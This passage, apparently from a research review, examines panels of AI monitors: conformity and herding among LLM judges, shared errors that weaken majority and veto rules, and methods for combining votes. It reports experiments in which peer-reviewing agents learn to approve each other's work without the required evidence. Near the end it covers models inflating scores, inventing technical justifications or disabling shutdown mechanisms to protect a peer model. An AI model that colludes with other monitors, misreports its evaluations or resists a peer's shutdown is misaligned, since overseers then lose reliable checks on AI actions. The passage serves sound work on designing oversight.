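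A good record can also make a judge more persuasive. Weng and colleagues ran one test in which six other agents gave a wrong answer straight away, and another in which they gave right answers for several rounds and then a wrong one. Llama 3 70B abandoned 14.7% of its correct answers in the first test and 44.4% in the second, and GPT-4o abandoned 24.4% and 37.9%. Gemma 2 27B abandoned fewer in the second test, 28.4% compared with 39.7% in the first. A company that displays each monitor's past accuracy next to its verdict may therefore make the other monitors more likely to follow the best one when it is wrong.

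Labels affect models' answers even when they contain no information. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to "Group Blue". A wrong majority from Group Blue persuaded them 16.4% of the time, and one from "Group Green" only 4.2%. A wrong majority of AI assistants persuaded them 17.4% of the time, and a wrong majority of humans 11.8%. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, however, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found that human experts carried more weight than other language models. The two results are compatible because the people in Soffer and colleagues' study were ordinary participants with no claim to expertise.

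Safety credentials are a particular concern for a panel of monitors. Conformity reached 35.8% when a wrong majority claimed to be safety-aligned or safety-audited and the one correct participant lacked that label. The labels were short and unverified, and appeared in the prompt. When verdicts are sealed, no monitor sees who else is voting or how they describe themselves, so neither groups nor credentials can affect the first vote.

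The pressure to conform generally grows with the number of participants who agree. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, one participant giving a wrong answer overturned 11.2% of correct answers on general knowledge, 36.5% on graduate-level science and 42.5% on obscure facts. These rates were roughly half to two thirds of those for a unanimous group. They are more relevant to a panel of three, where the second monitor sees only one verdict and the third sees two. In the sentence experiment, the effect hardly grew beyond five participants.

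Weng and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B with six agents that had been wrong in earlier rounds but were right in the last one. The model's "conformity rate" fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the largest group that agreed shrank from six agents to three. In this test the model was rejecting correct advice from agents it had come to distrust, which is a different fault from following a wrong majority.

The evidence on a single dissenter is mixed. One correct answer among the wrong ones reduced conformity by 7.5 points on general knowledge in Hussain and Nielbo's tests, but made no difference on average in Soffer and colleagues' tests. In the latter, the largest models conformed slightly less often, while some smaller ones conformed more often until correct answers were close to a majority. In Asch's experiment with people, one ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. A company should not expect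 one honest monitor to have the same effect on an open panel.

Monitors may not reveal in their explanations that they followed an earlier verdict. Weng and colleagues questioned models about answers on which they had conformed. Llama 3 70B reported the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260.

### Cascades and debates

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the other participants' answers themselves. This keeps the pressure constant, but it can't show what happens when one model's choice influences the next. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let agents' choices influence later ones. They used 13 models and 168,480 agents, and copied the design of Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs.

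Each agent picked four titles from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing anyone else's choices. Sixteen groups of 720 other agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received in their own group. In eight of those groups, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

Visible counts changed the results for all 13 models. For 12 of them, when only the counts were visible, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. This held for all 13 when the list was also sorted by popularity. Groups with the same model and songs ended up with different favourites, depending on their early choices.

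In 15 of the 16 human groups in Music Lab, popularity moved closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the experiment. When the list was ordered by popularity, the AI groups showed no such recovery on average. More capable models herded less. GPT-5 deviated from its independent choices about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B deviated more than eight times as much.

The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to the songs and the models only read lyrics. Song recommendations also have no correct answer, and a panel of three monitors is far smaller than a group of 720 agents. A company's case history is a closer parallel to the experiment. If monitors can see how often earlier panels approved similar requests, a few careless approvals at the start could influence hundreds of later ones. Sealing the verdicts on each new case would not prevent this, because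 the influence comes from closed cases.

Debate among judges can also make biases worse. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four biases in AI judges, including the bandwagon effect, in which a judge favours an answer because others are said to prefer it. The biases increased sharply after the first exchange between judges and stayed high in later rounds. They increased less when an additional model reviewed judgements that others had already made. This suggests giving the sealed verdicts to a separate reviewer rather than letting the monitors debate them.

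### What a seal leaves in the prompt

Hiding monitors' verdicts from one another removes only one source of influence. The six models in Hu and Qu's study never saw one another's votes, so their panel was in effect already sealed. The panel still raised a false alarm on every harmless item once all six models had read the invented peers' message.

A majority vote could not correct this, because the message pushed all the models the same way. The average model's false alarm rate was 56.5% when the six peers said nothing about the item and 87.5% when they called it unsafe. Panels of three drawn from the six models still raised false alarms on at least 99.6% of harmless items. When the models judged the items a second time with six peers who declined to comment, the panel's false alarm rate was 43.0%, about twice the rate from their first votes, cast alone. The increase could come from the silent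 peers or from being asked again, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

A case summary that calls the request suspicious, or the agent's claim that a manager has already approved it, could influence a panel of monitors in the same way. Every monitor would read it before voting, and their sealed verdicts would then agree for a reason unrelated to the evidence. The resulting mistakes would add to those that separate judges share even without a misleading prompt in common, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured.

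Most of the models resisted pushes towards "safe", so a reassuring summary might do less harm than an alarming one, but Qwen2.5 7B often followed pushes in both directions. Hu and Qu recommend testing a panel with the same messages and summaries it will receive in use. A company could run cases with known answers twice, once with the full briefing and once with only the request, the permissions and the log. If the verdicts differ, it should remove the conclusions from the briefing and keep the evidence.

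## Measurements of errors that separate AI judges share

A misleading case summary is only one reason why monitors that never see each other's verdicts can make the same mistake. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) name several others in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*: language models learn from much of the same text, have similar internal designs and often receive the same prompt. In the database case, all three monitors might have learned from the same online guides that support tools usually need write access, and each would then approve the request for the same bad reason.

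### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers measure shared errors with a correlation, usually written ρ. It is 0 if two judges err on the same cases as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. If two monitors each err on 20% of cases, they err together on 4% of cases when ρ is 0, and on 0.04 + 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 11.2% when ρ is 0.45.

For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

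n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics. When judges err together, the share of the panel that is wrong swings more from case to case, and the formula gives the number of independent judges whose share would swing as much. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.45 are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.45) = 1.96 votes.

Adding judges barely helps. With a correlation of 0.45, a panel of three is equivalent to 1.6 independent votes, and even a huge panel is equivalent to only 1/0.45, or 2.2.

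### Nine judges who voted alone

Guneet Kohli measured these correlations in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven developers. In two of the datasets, a judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, it chose the better of two explanations. Each item in these three datasets had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli took the most common label as the correct answer. A fourth test, RewardBench, used pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer is known to be better. The judges answered 1,000 items in each test.

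To measure how much shared errors weaken a panel, Kohli simulated panels whose members made mistakes independently of one another. The simulated judges made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, at the same rates at each of three levels of difficulty.

| | Sentence pairs, first set | Sentence pairs, second set | Explanations | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
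| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. On the first set of sentence pairs, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

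No judge saw another's answer, so the panel was in effect sealed, and what Kohli calls "herding" was not copying.

The best single judge matched the panel on the first dataset and beat it on the other three. A company could use this only if it knew which judge was best, and that varied by dataset. Qwen3-32B did best on the first set of sentence pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the second set and on RewardBench. Smaller panels lost little. Five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, compared with 2.18 for all nine. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone slightly raised the panel's accuracy, by at most 1.3 points (for Gemini 2.5 Pro).

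Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it did worst on RewardBench, where the answers are not in dispute. The texts were also much shorter than an agent's log. Monitors reading a long log might overlook different details, which would lower the correlation between their errors. But one persuasive ticket might also mislead them all, which would raise it.

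Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on the first dataset from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning made models less likely to follow a wrong majority. Reasoning may therefore make monitors harder to sway but their mistakes more alike.

### Better models share more of their mistakes

Larger surveys of models also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the one with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language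 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% there, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Those rates don't carry over directly to a panel that answers "safe" or "unsafe", because two monitors that are both wrong then always agree. The important measurement is how often both are wrong on the same case. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that removes the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even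 though each was compared only with models from other developers.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. The pattern held after they controlled for the models' accuracy. A whole panel of monitors could therefore be lenient towards an agent that makes the same kinds of mistakes as they do.

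The trend continues in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their three votes were worth 1.4 independent votes. On 300 pairs from a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, no better than the models' individual average of 71%.

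Using monitors from different companies seems to do little to reduce shared errors. In the same study, correlations averaged 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kohli found a slightly larger difference, 0.39 for models from different companies and 0.44 for models from the same company, but the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60.

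Mixing strong and weak models had a larger effect. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes on RewardBench rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

The effective number of votes can mislead because it doesn't account for each judge's accuracy. Suppose the trio gained a fourth member that voted by coin toss. Its errors would be unrelated to the others', so the average correlation would fall from 0.56 to 0.28 and the effective number would rise from 1.4 to 2.2, even though the new votes would give the company no more information about any case. The company should choose monitors by testing the whole panel's accuracy and use the effective number to judge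 how much weight to give their agreement.

### What shared misses do to a counting rule

Under the single-objection rule, any "unsafe" verdict blocks an action, so a harmful action goes through only if every monitor misses it. If monitors A, B and C each miss 20% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, 0.2³ = 0.8% of harmful actions get past all three.

Now suppose that one harmful action in ten fools all three monitors, and that their other misses are independent. Each monitor still misses 20% overall, so it misses 11.1% of the remaining actions, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. All three then miss

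0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 10.1%,

more than twelve times as many as before. This is not an extreme assumption. The misses in the example have a correlation of 0.44, the same as the average for all errors in Kohli's RewardBench test.

False alarms need the same analysis. For example, each of three monitors might flag 10% of harmless actions, with all three flagging the same 5% when they share errors.

| Rule | Harmful actions approved, independent errors | Harmful actions approved, shared errors | Harmless actions blocked, independent errors | Harmless actions blocked, shared errors |
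|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor decides | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority decides | 10.4% | 13.1% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Any "unsafe" verdict blocks | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

Shared errors remove most of the safety that the single-objection rule seemed to offer. The rule still approves fewer harmful actions than majority rule, but only about a quarter fewer, and it blocks more than three times as many harmless ones. Among 1,000 flagged actions, 100 of them harmful, it stops about three more harmful actions than majority rule and blocks about 121 more harmless ones. It is therefore worth using if approving a harmful action is more than about 41 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. With independent errors, the threshold would be about 23 times.

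Which rule is better depends on the pattern of errors as well as their average correlation. If B makes exactly the same mistakes as A while C's are independent, the average correlation is only 0.33. The majority misses 20% of harmful actions, because A and B outvote C whenever they are wrong, while the single-objection rule misses only 4%. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors clustered in a subgroup of their judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable.

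*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured both rules on real judges. Three small models had to accept or reject factual claims from memory. The researchers had made some claims false by changing a number or a name. Accepting a false claim corresponds to approving a harmful action.

| Change that made claims false | Rule for accepting | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
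| A number | Majority | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| A number | All three must accept | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| A name | Majority | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| A name | All three must accept | 3.5% | 39.4% |

Requiring all three judges to accept a claim reduced false acceptances by at least half, but also rejected many more true claims. The benefit was limited because the judges tended to miss the same false claims. Among false claims that a stronger model could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number, 3 times the rate expected if their misses were independent, and 3.1% of those with a changed name, 18 times the expected rate.

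A test with database queries showed a similar trade-off. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, had panels of one to six open models review 492 AI-written queries, and accepted a query only if every model in the panel accepted it. Larger panels accepted fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones, and results varied considerably among panels of the same size, depending on their members. Some single judges accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. The study did not test majority rule. Its judges also looked for honest mistakes, while a monitor may face an agent trying to mislead it.

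### What three "safe" verdicts can mean

Suppose one flagged action in ten is harmful and the reveal shows three "safe" verdicts. By Bayes' rule, with the error rates above, the remaining chance of harm is 0.12% if the monitors' errors are independent and 1.4% if they share errors as in the example. If all three are colluding and approve everything, the chance is still 10%, because the verdicts carry no information.

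A seal shows that no monitor copied another's verdict during the round. It cannot show whether the monitors agreed because the action was safe, because the same ticket fooled them, or because they shared an aim, since the record looks identical in each case. Shared error and collusion are also hard to tell apart afterwards, because both produce the same wrong verdicts on the same cases.

Some human checks must go to cases that the monitors unanimously approve, because checking only the cases on which they disagree misses the errors they all share. Zhou and Lin tested a version of this by rechecking only split decisions against a trusted reference. The panel still accepted 20.1% of the claims with a changed number and 3.5% of those with a changed name, exactly the claims that all three judges had wrongly accepted. Companies can also use cases with known answers to estimate how often the panel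 is unanimously wrong, but only for the kinds of action those cases cover.

### Counting votes more cleverly

If the company knows how its monitors' errors depend on each other, it can account for this when it combines their votes. Suppose flagged actions are equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and monitor A answers "unsafe" while B and C answer "safe". A answers "unsafe" on 75% of harmful actions and 25% of harmless ones. On harmless actions, B and C each answer "safe" 75% of the time, independently of each other. On harmful actions, each answers "safe" 35% of the time, but they tend to be wrong about the same tickets, so both answer "safe" 30% of the time instead of the 12% that independence would give.

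If the company treats the votes as independent, the odds that the action is safe are

(0.75² / 0.35²) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 1.53,

or a probability of 60%. With the true figure for B and C, the odds are

(0.75² / 0.30) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 0.625,

or 38%. The company should block the action even though the majority approved it.

Balasubramanian and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning. In their model, each judge has a tendency to vote yes, each pair of judges has a tendency to agree, and both tendencies depend on the correct answer. The model estimates these tendencies from a large set of past votes without knowing the correct answers. They also prove that in some situations weighted voting keeps making mistakes no matter how many judges are added, while a rule that uses the pattern of agreement becomes almost always right. According to the conference poster, with ten judges the best version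 of the model classified toxic comments correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a weighted majority. For judging whether a search result was relevant, the figures were 91.2% and 82.0%.

Kohli was less successful with other methods. Weighting judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. A method based on correlations closed 21% of it on RewardBench but made the panel worse on the explanations dataset. Kohli did not test the model that Balasubramanian and colleagues use, so their results do not contradict each other. For monitoring, the main concern is that any such method learns from past cases. If an attacker finds a new way to fool A and B together, the old votes will not reflect that dependence.

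Other work tries to limit the damage from one corrupted judge. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) show in *RoPoLL* that a single judge with a large enough error can move an average by any amount. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, which withstands corruption of just under half the panel. When each score is a single number, this is the ordinary median. If three monitors score a request's risk as 8, 7 and 0, the average is 5 and the median is 7, so a company that blocks anything above 6 would approve the request using the average but block it using the median. In their tests, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4% when no scores were corrupted.

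This method offers less to a panel that votes "safe" or "unsafe", because a majority vote among three monitors already withstands one bad vote. Neither method helps when two of the three are wrong together. Acharya and colleagues found that three of their judges were worth only about 1.5 votes. The corruption in their experiments was artificial, so the tests do not show how well the method works against a monitor that chooses when to lie.

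### Giving monitors different evidence

A better way of counting verdicts cannot supply a fact that none of the monitors had. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference for each claim, the panel rejected every claim with a changed number or name and accepted every true one. Of 190 false scientific claims, the number that all three judges accepted fell from ten to none, though the errors that remained were still correlated.

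These conditions were favourable because the references were correct and addressed the claim directly. When a weak search tool supplied the references for scientific claims, and only claims the panel had first accepted were checked again, false acceptances still fell from 21.1% to 1.6%. But the panel accepted only 29.5% of true claims, down from 59.5%.

A forged reference would mislead every monitor that reads it, so Zanolini recommends giving monitors different records. In his payment tests, requiring approval based on two separate sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. For the database request, one monitor could read the ticket, another the company's own list of approved accounts, and a third the agent's log.

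Outside records do not help a panel catch every kind of mistake. Zhou and Lin also tested claims that contradicted themselves. The panel accepted 1.3% of these when it judged from memory and 13.8% when it had a reference for every claim. A panel may therefore need a monitor that checks whether the request makes sense on its own, as well as monitors that compare it with the records.

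## Experiments on collusion between AI agents that check each other

Experiments can show whether a unanimous panel weighed the evidence or stopped checking it, because the researchers know what evidence each model had when it gave its verdict. A company's records rarely show this. In the most relevant experiment, two agents repeatedly review each other's work, and most pairs end up approving it without the evidence their instructions require.

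### A rule the agents cannot satisfy

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang published this peer-verification game in September 2026. *PROVE* and *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) both reuse its prompts and describe how it works. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as testing whether a short program has a bug. They exchange messages, and then each approves or rejects the other's work.

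The rule allows an agent to approve only if it has received the complete log of its partner's work, with nothing shortened or summarised. But each message is limited to 200 characters, so five rounds allow about 1,000, and a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rule requires each agent to reject. An episode counts as collusive if both agents approve anyway.

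An agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges the agent's work correctly. After the vote, it learns its reward and whether each verdict was right. It then writes a private note about the result, and the note stays in its memory.

In the prompts that Cahyono reprints, neither agent sees the other's verdict before both have voted. The game already works like a sealed round in that respect, yet its agents still collude. But they can talk to each other before the vote, so an agent can announce how it intends to vote or offer to exchange approvals.

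In a small test with one model, GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono closed the message channel. Agents that had already begun to collude then approved in 4 of 60 verdicts, compared with 50 of 60 in a similar test with messages. The messages also carried the only evidence the agents had, so the result is a weaker argument for cutting off communication than it seems. Monitors on a panel would still have the case file, so a careless monitor would still have something to base an approval on.

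### How often each model gave in

Across ten models, 93.6% of runs contained collusion. The table shows each model's rate on ten of the game's fifty task sequences. *PROVE* calculated the table's rates from the runs that Shi and colleagues released.

| Model | Episodes in which both agents approved | Runs with at least one such episode | Agents' own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
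| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 86.0% |

Collusion never appeared in the first episode, so the agents did not start with a plan to approve everything. Some pairs negotiated openly. One Gemini agent proposed that, since neither could send a full log, both should approve if the other's conclusions seemed reasonable.

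Cahyono examined 45 pairs of agents that had begun to collude, using an AI judge to look for an agreement between them, either a mutual promise to approve or a looser rule that both accepted. The judge found an agreement in 5 of 15 Gemini pairs, 4 of 15 DeepSeek pairs and none of the 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs. The other 36 pairs colluded without an agreement that the judge could detect.

Those 36 could include both agents that followed their partner's lead and agents that relaxed the rule separately, and the judge's test does not distinguish them. When *PROVE* paired an ordinary Qwen agent with one trained to keep rejecting, the ordinary agent still approved without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, only slightly less than the 72.5% beside another ordinary agent. In Cahyono's experiment, however, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents approved less often after a newcomer that always rejected replaced their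 partner. A partner's example seems to matter for some models, but an agent can also learn to break the rule by itself.

### Why the feedback rewards approval

The agents learn from accurate feedback. Let p be the probability that the partner's work is correct. An agent without the log earns an average of 10p points for its verdict if it approves and 10(1 − p) if it rejects, so approving earns more whenever p is above one half. The Qwen model studied in *PROVE* solved about 87% of its tasks, so approving its work unread earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule required, earned 1.3.

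This feedback is visible in the agents' private notes. An agent rejects, learns that its verdict was wrong, and writes that it should be more flexible about the log next time. In the released runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote such a note before they first approved without the log. Qwen agents that had been rejecting switched to approving in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

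An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for approving faulty work. Suppose that a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1, but that approving faulty work costs a further λ points. Without the log, the average rewards are

approve: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Approving therefore still pays as long as

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

With p at 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48 / 0.13, or about 11.4, and the penalty must exceed that for following the rule to be the better choice. It must exceed 36 if partners are right 95% of the time and 196 if they are right 99% of the time, so better agents make the problem worse. The table gives this some support. The five models that solved the most tasks all colluded in at least 68% of episodes, and four of the other five colluded in 56% or fewer. But ten models are too few to settle the point, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is a clear exception.

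Unlike these agents, a panel's monitors can read the evidence, which makes honesty easier to reward. Suppose that 90% of flagged actions are harmless and that an honest monitor errs on one case in five, whether the action is safe or harmful. If the company tells monitors only whether they were right, an honest monitor is told it was right 80% of the time, and a monitor that approves everything is told so 90% of the time. With the same scoring as above, blind approval earns 0.8 − 0.1λ on average and honest reading earns 0.6 − 0.02λ. Honest reading therefore scores higher once the penalty λ exceeds 2.5, a much smaller penalty than the agents in the game would need. Without any penalty, the incentive to approve blindly is the same as in the game.

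### Training agents to wait for the log

*PROVE* proposes rewarding the evidence behind a verdict instead. During training, if the complete log had arrived, an agent gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for an incorrect verdict. If the log had not arrived, the agent lost a point for approving and scored zero for rejecting, whether or not the partner's work was correct. The training also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks, and they did worse at those tasks without this reward.

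The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes and tested it on ten-episode games with new task sequences. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, and the agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before.

The trained agents still saw the old feedback, which marked 86% of their rejections without the log as wrong. They wrote notes relaxing the rule after 32% of such feedback instead of 78%, and acted on those notes in the next episode 9% of the time instead of 72%. They also mostly followed the rule when paired with an ordinary partner, approving without the log in 8.5% of their verdicts.

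These effects are large, but they come from one model of moderate size playing one game in pairs. The effect of the training carried over to a reworded rule and to different message limits, but the researchers did not test it on another kind of rule. The effect was also less complete when the log could be sent, as the trained agents still approved without an exact copy of the complete log in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. Many of these approvals, however, followed a copy that was nearly complete or only formatted differently.

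The method also needs software that can tell whether the evidence arrived. A company could check that a monitor had opened the agent's log and the list of approved accounts before it voted on the database request. Checking whether the monitor had understood them would be harder. Rewarding monitors for opening files might produce ones that open every file and still judge carelessly.

### What carries over between rounds

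Feedback starts the collusion, so Cahyono tested whether removing the feedback would end it. He used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 15 pairs for each model, in a version of the game with two rounds of messages. He let each pair play until both agents had approved in two episodes, saved the history, and continued it several times from that point, with one thing changed each time. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents approved without the log.

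| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward and feedback stop, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward and feedback stop, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for each approval without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
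| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of 450 episodes. The reward was therefore necessary to start the collusion but not to continue it. Most pairs continued even under the unexplained penalty, which took away 10 points for each approval without the log. A correct verdict could earn no more than that, so approving could no longer gain them points. However, they had only four episodes in which to notice the change.

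Memory sustained the habit, but deleting part of it did not reliably stop the collusion because different models depended on different parts. According to *PROVE*, Shi and colleagues also found that limiting the agents' history reduced collusion. Cahyono's pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs shows how this can happen. After the reward stopped, pairs with full memory colluded in 72% of the next ten episodes. Pairs that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five and none of the next five, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Pairs that remembered only two episodes stopped colluding at once.

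Replacing one agent ended joint approval only while the reward was off. The remaining agent then still approved without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini, but the newcomer never did. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to approve as well. Among Gemini pairs, collusion appeared within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs with one experienced colluder and in 4 of 15 with two new agents. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

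This limits the value of varying which monitors a company groups together, as the earlier discussion of bidding rings advised. Regrouping does not remove a habit that each monitor retains, and it may spread that habit to new partners if the feedback still rewards it.

Sealing has the same limit, because it controls only what a monitor sees during a round, and these agents learned to collude from what they saw afterwards. A company should start each case in a fresh context and keep the results of past cases with the auditor. Training the monitors on those results can recreate the problem in the model's weights, where deleting the memory will not help. Random checks against a trusted answer can counter this if the scoring gives no credit for approving everything, as with the subtraction described earlier.

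It also helps to give agents a rule they can follow. When Cahyono told colluding agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work, they approved only 2 of 135 faulty items. Their earlier instruction had been impossible to follow, so accepting a summary was fairly reasonable. A monitor told to "verify every permission" is in much the same position if it cannot open the permissions list.

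The persistence rates may be somewhat higher than those for collusion in general, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. They may also depend on the task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of testing code, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended their collusion.

### Matching answers without messages or memory

Monitors that start with a fresh context and cannot communicate can still predict one another, because they may find the same answer obvious. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested this in more than 20 models, using 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants had to pick any answer, guess what another person would pick, or try to choose the same answer as an unseen partner.

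The measure of agreement was the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1. Seven leading open models matched one another more often than people did when simply told to pick. When asked to guess or coordinate, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They had trouble where the natural choice depended on subtle cultural knowledge.

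The simple picking task is the closest comparison to a panel, since nobody asks monitors to match. The models' agreement on that task probably reflects similar habits more than any attempt to coordinate. Models from the same family matched even more often. Mixing developers may therefore help more with arbitrary choices than with mistakes about evidence, where Hossain and colleagues found that it made almost no difference.

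More reasoning did not clearly improve matching and sometimes reduced it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. A company can stop this habit from producing agreement by shuffling the possible verdicts separately for each monitor.

Models can also match another player's choices when their interests partly conflict. In one game, two players each assigned disks on a board to themselves or to the other player, and both lost points on any disk they assigned differently. GPT-oss-120B, playing against choices recorded from people, did about as well as a program that gave each disk to the nearer player. None of these tests included evidence about a correct answer, so they show how monitors might agree when the file doesn't settle a case, but reveal little about whether monitors would ignore a clear warning.

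### Protecting a peer from a bad review

The colluders in Cahyono's game showed little loyalty. An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log, and the partner would lose 10 points if they honestly answered "no". The colluders did not lie in any of their 60 answers. They also approved only 2 of 27 pieces of wrong work when the partner admitted that the work might be wrong and asked for a favour.

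Other experiments give models more reason to protect a peer. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by a team that includes Dawn Song and Yujin Potter, tested eight models, and all of them sometimes acted to prevent another model's shutdown without being told to. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A model had to assess another model's work at a fictional company, and an accurate low score would get the other model shut down. Some models raised the score enough to keep their peer running. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct.

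The behaviour was more common when the documents described a good working relationship with the peer, but it also occurred when they described a bad one. The most quoted rate, over 99%, is how often Gemini 3 Flash disabled a shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer, not how often models inflated scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and asking for an appeal on its peer's behalf. A company can act on an open refusal, but an inflated score looks like an ordinary favourable review.

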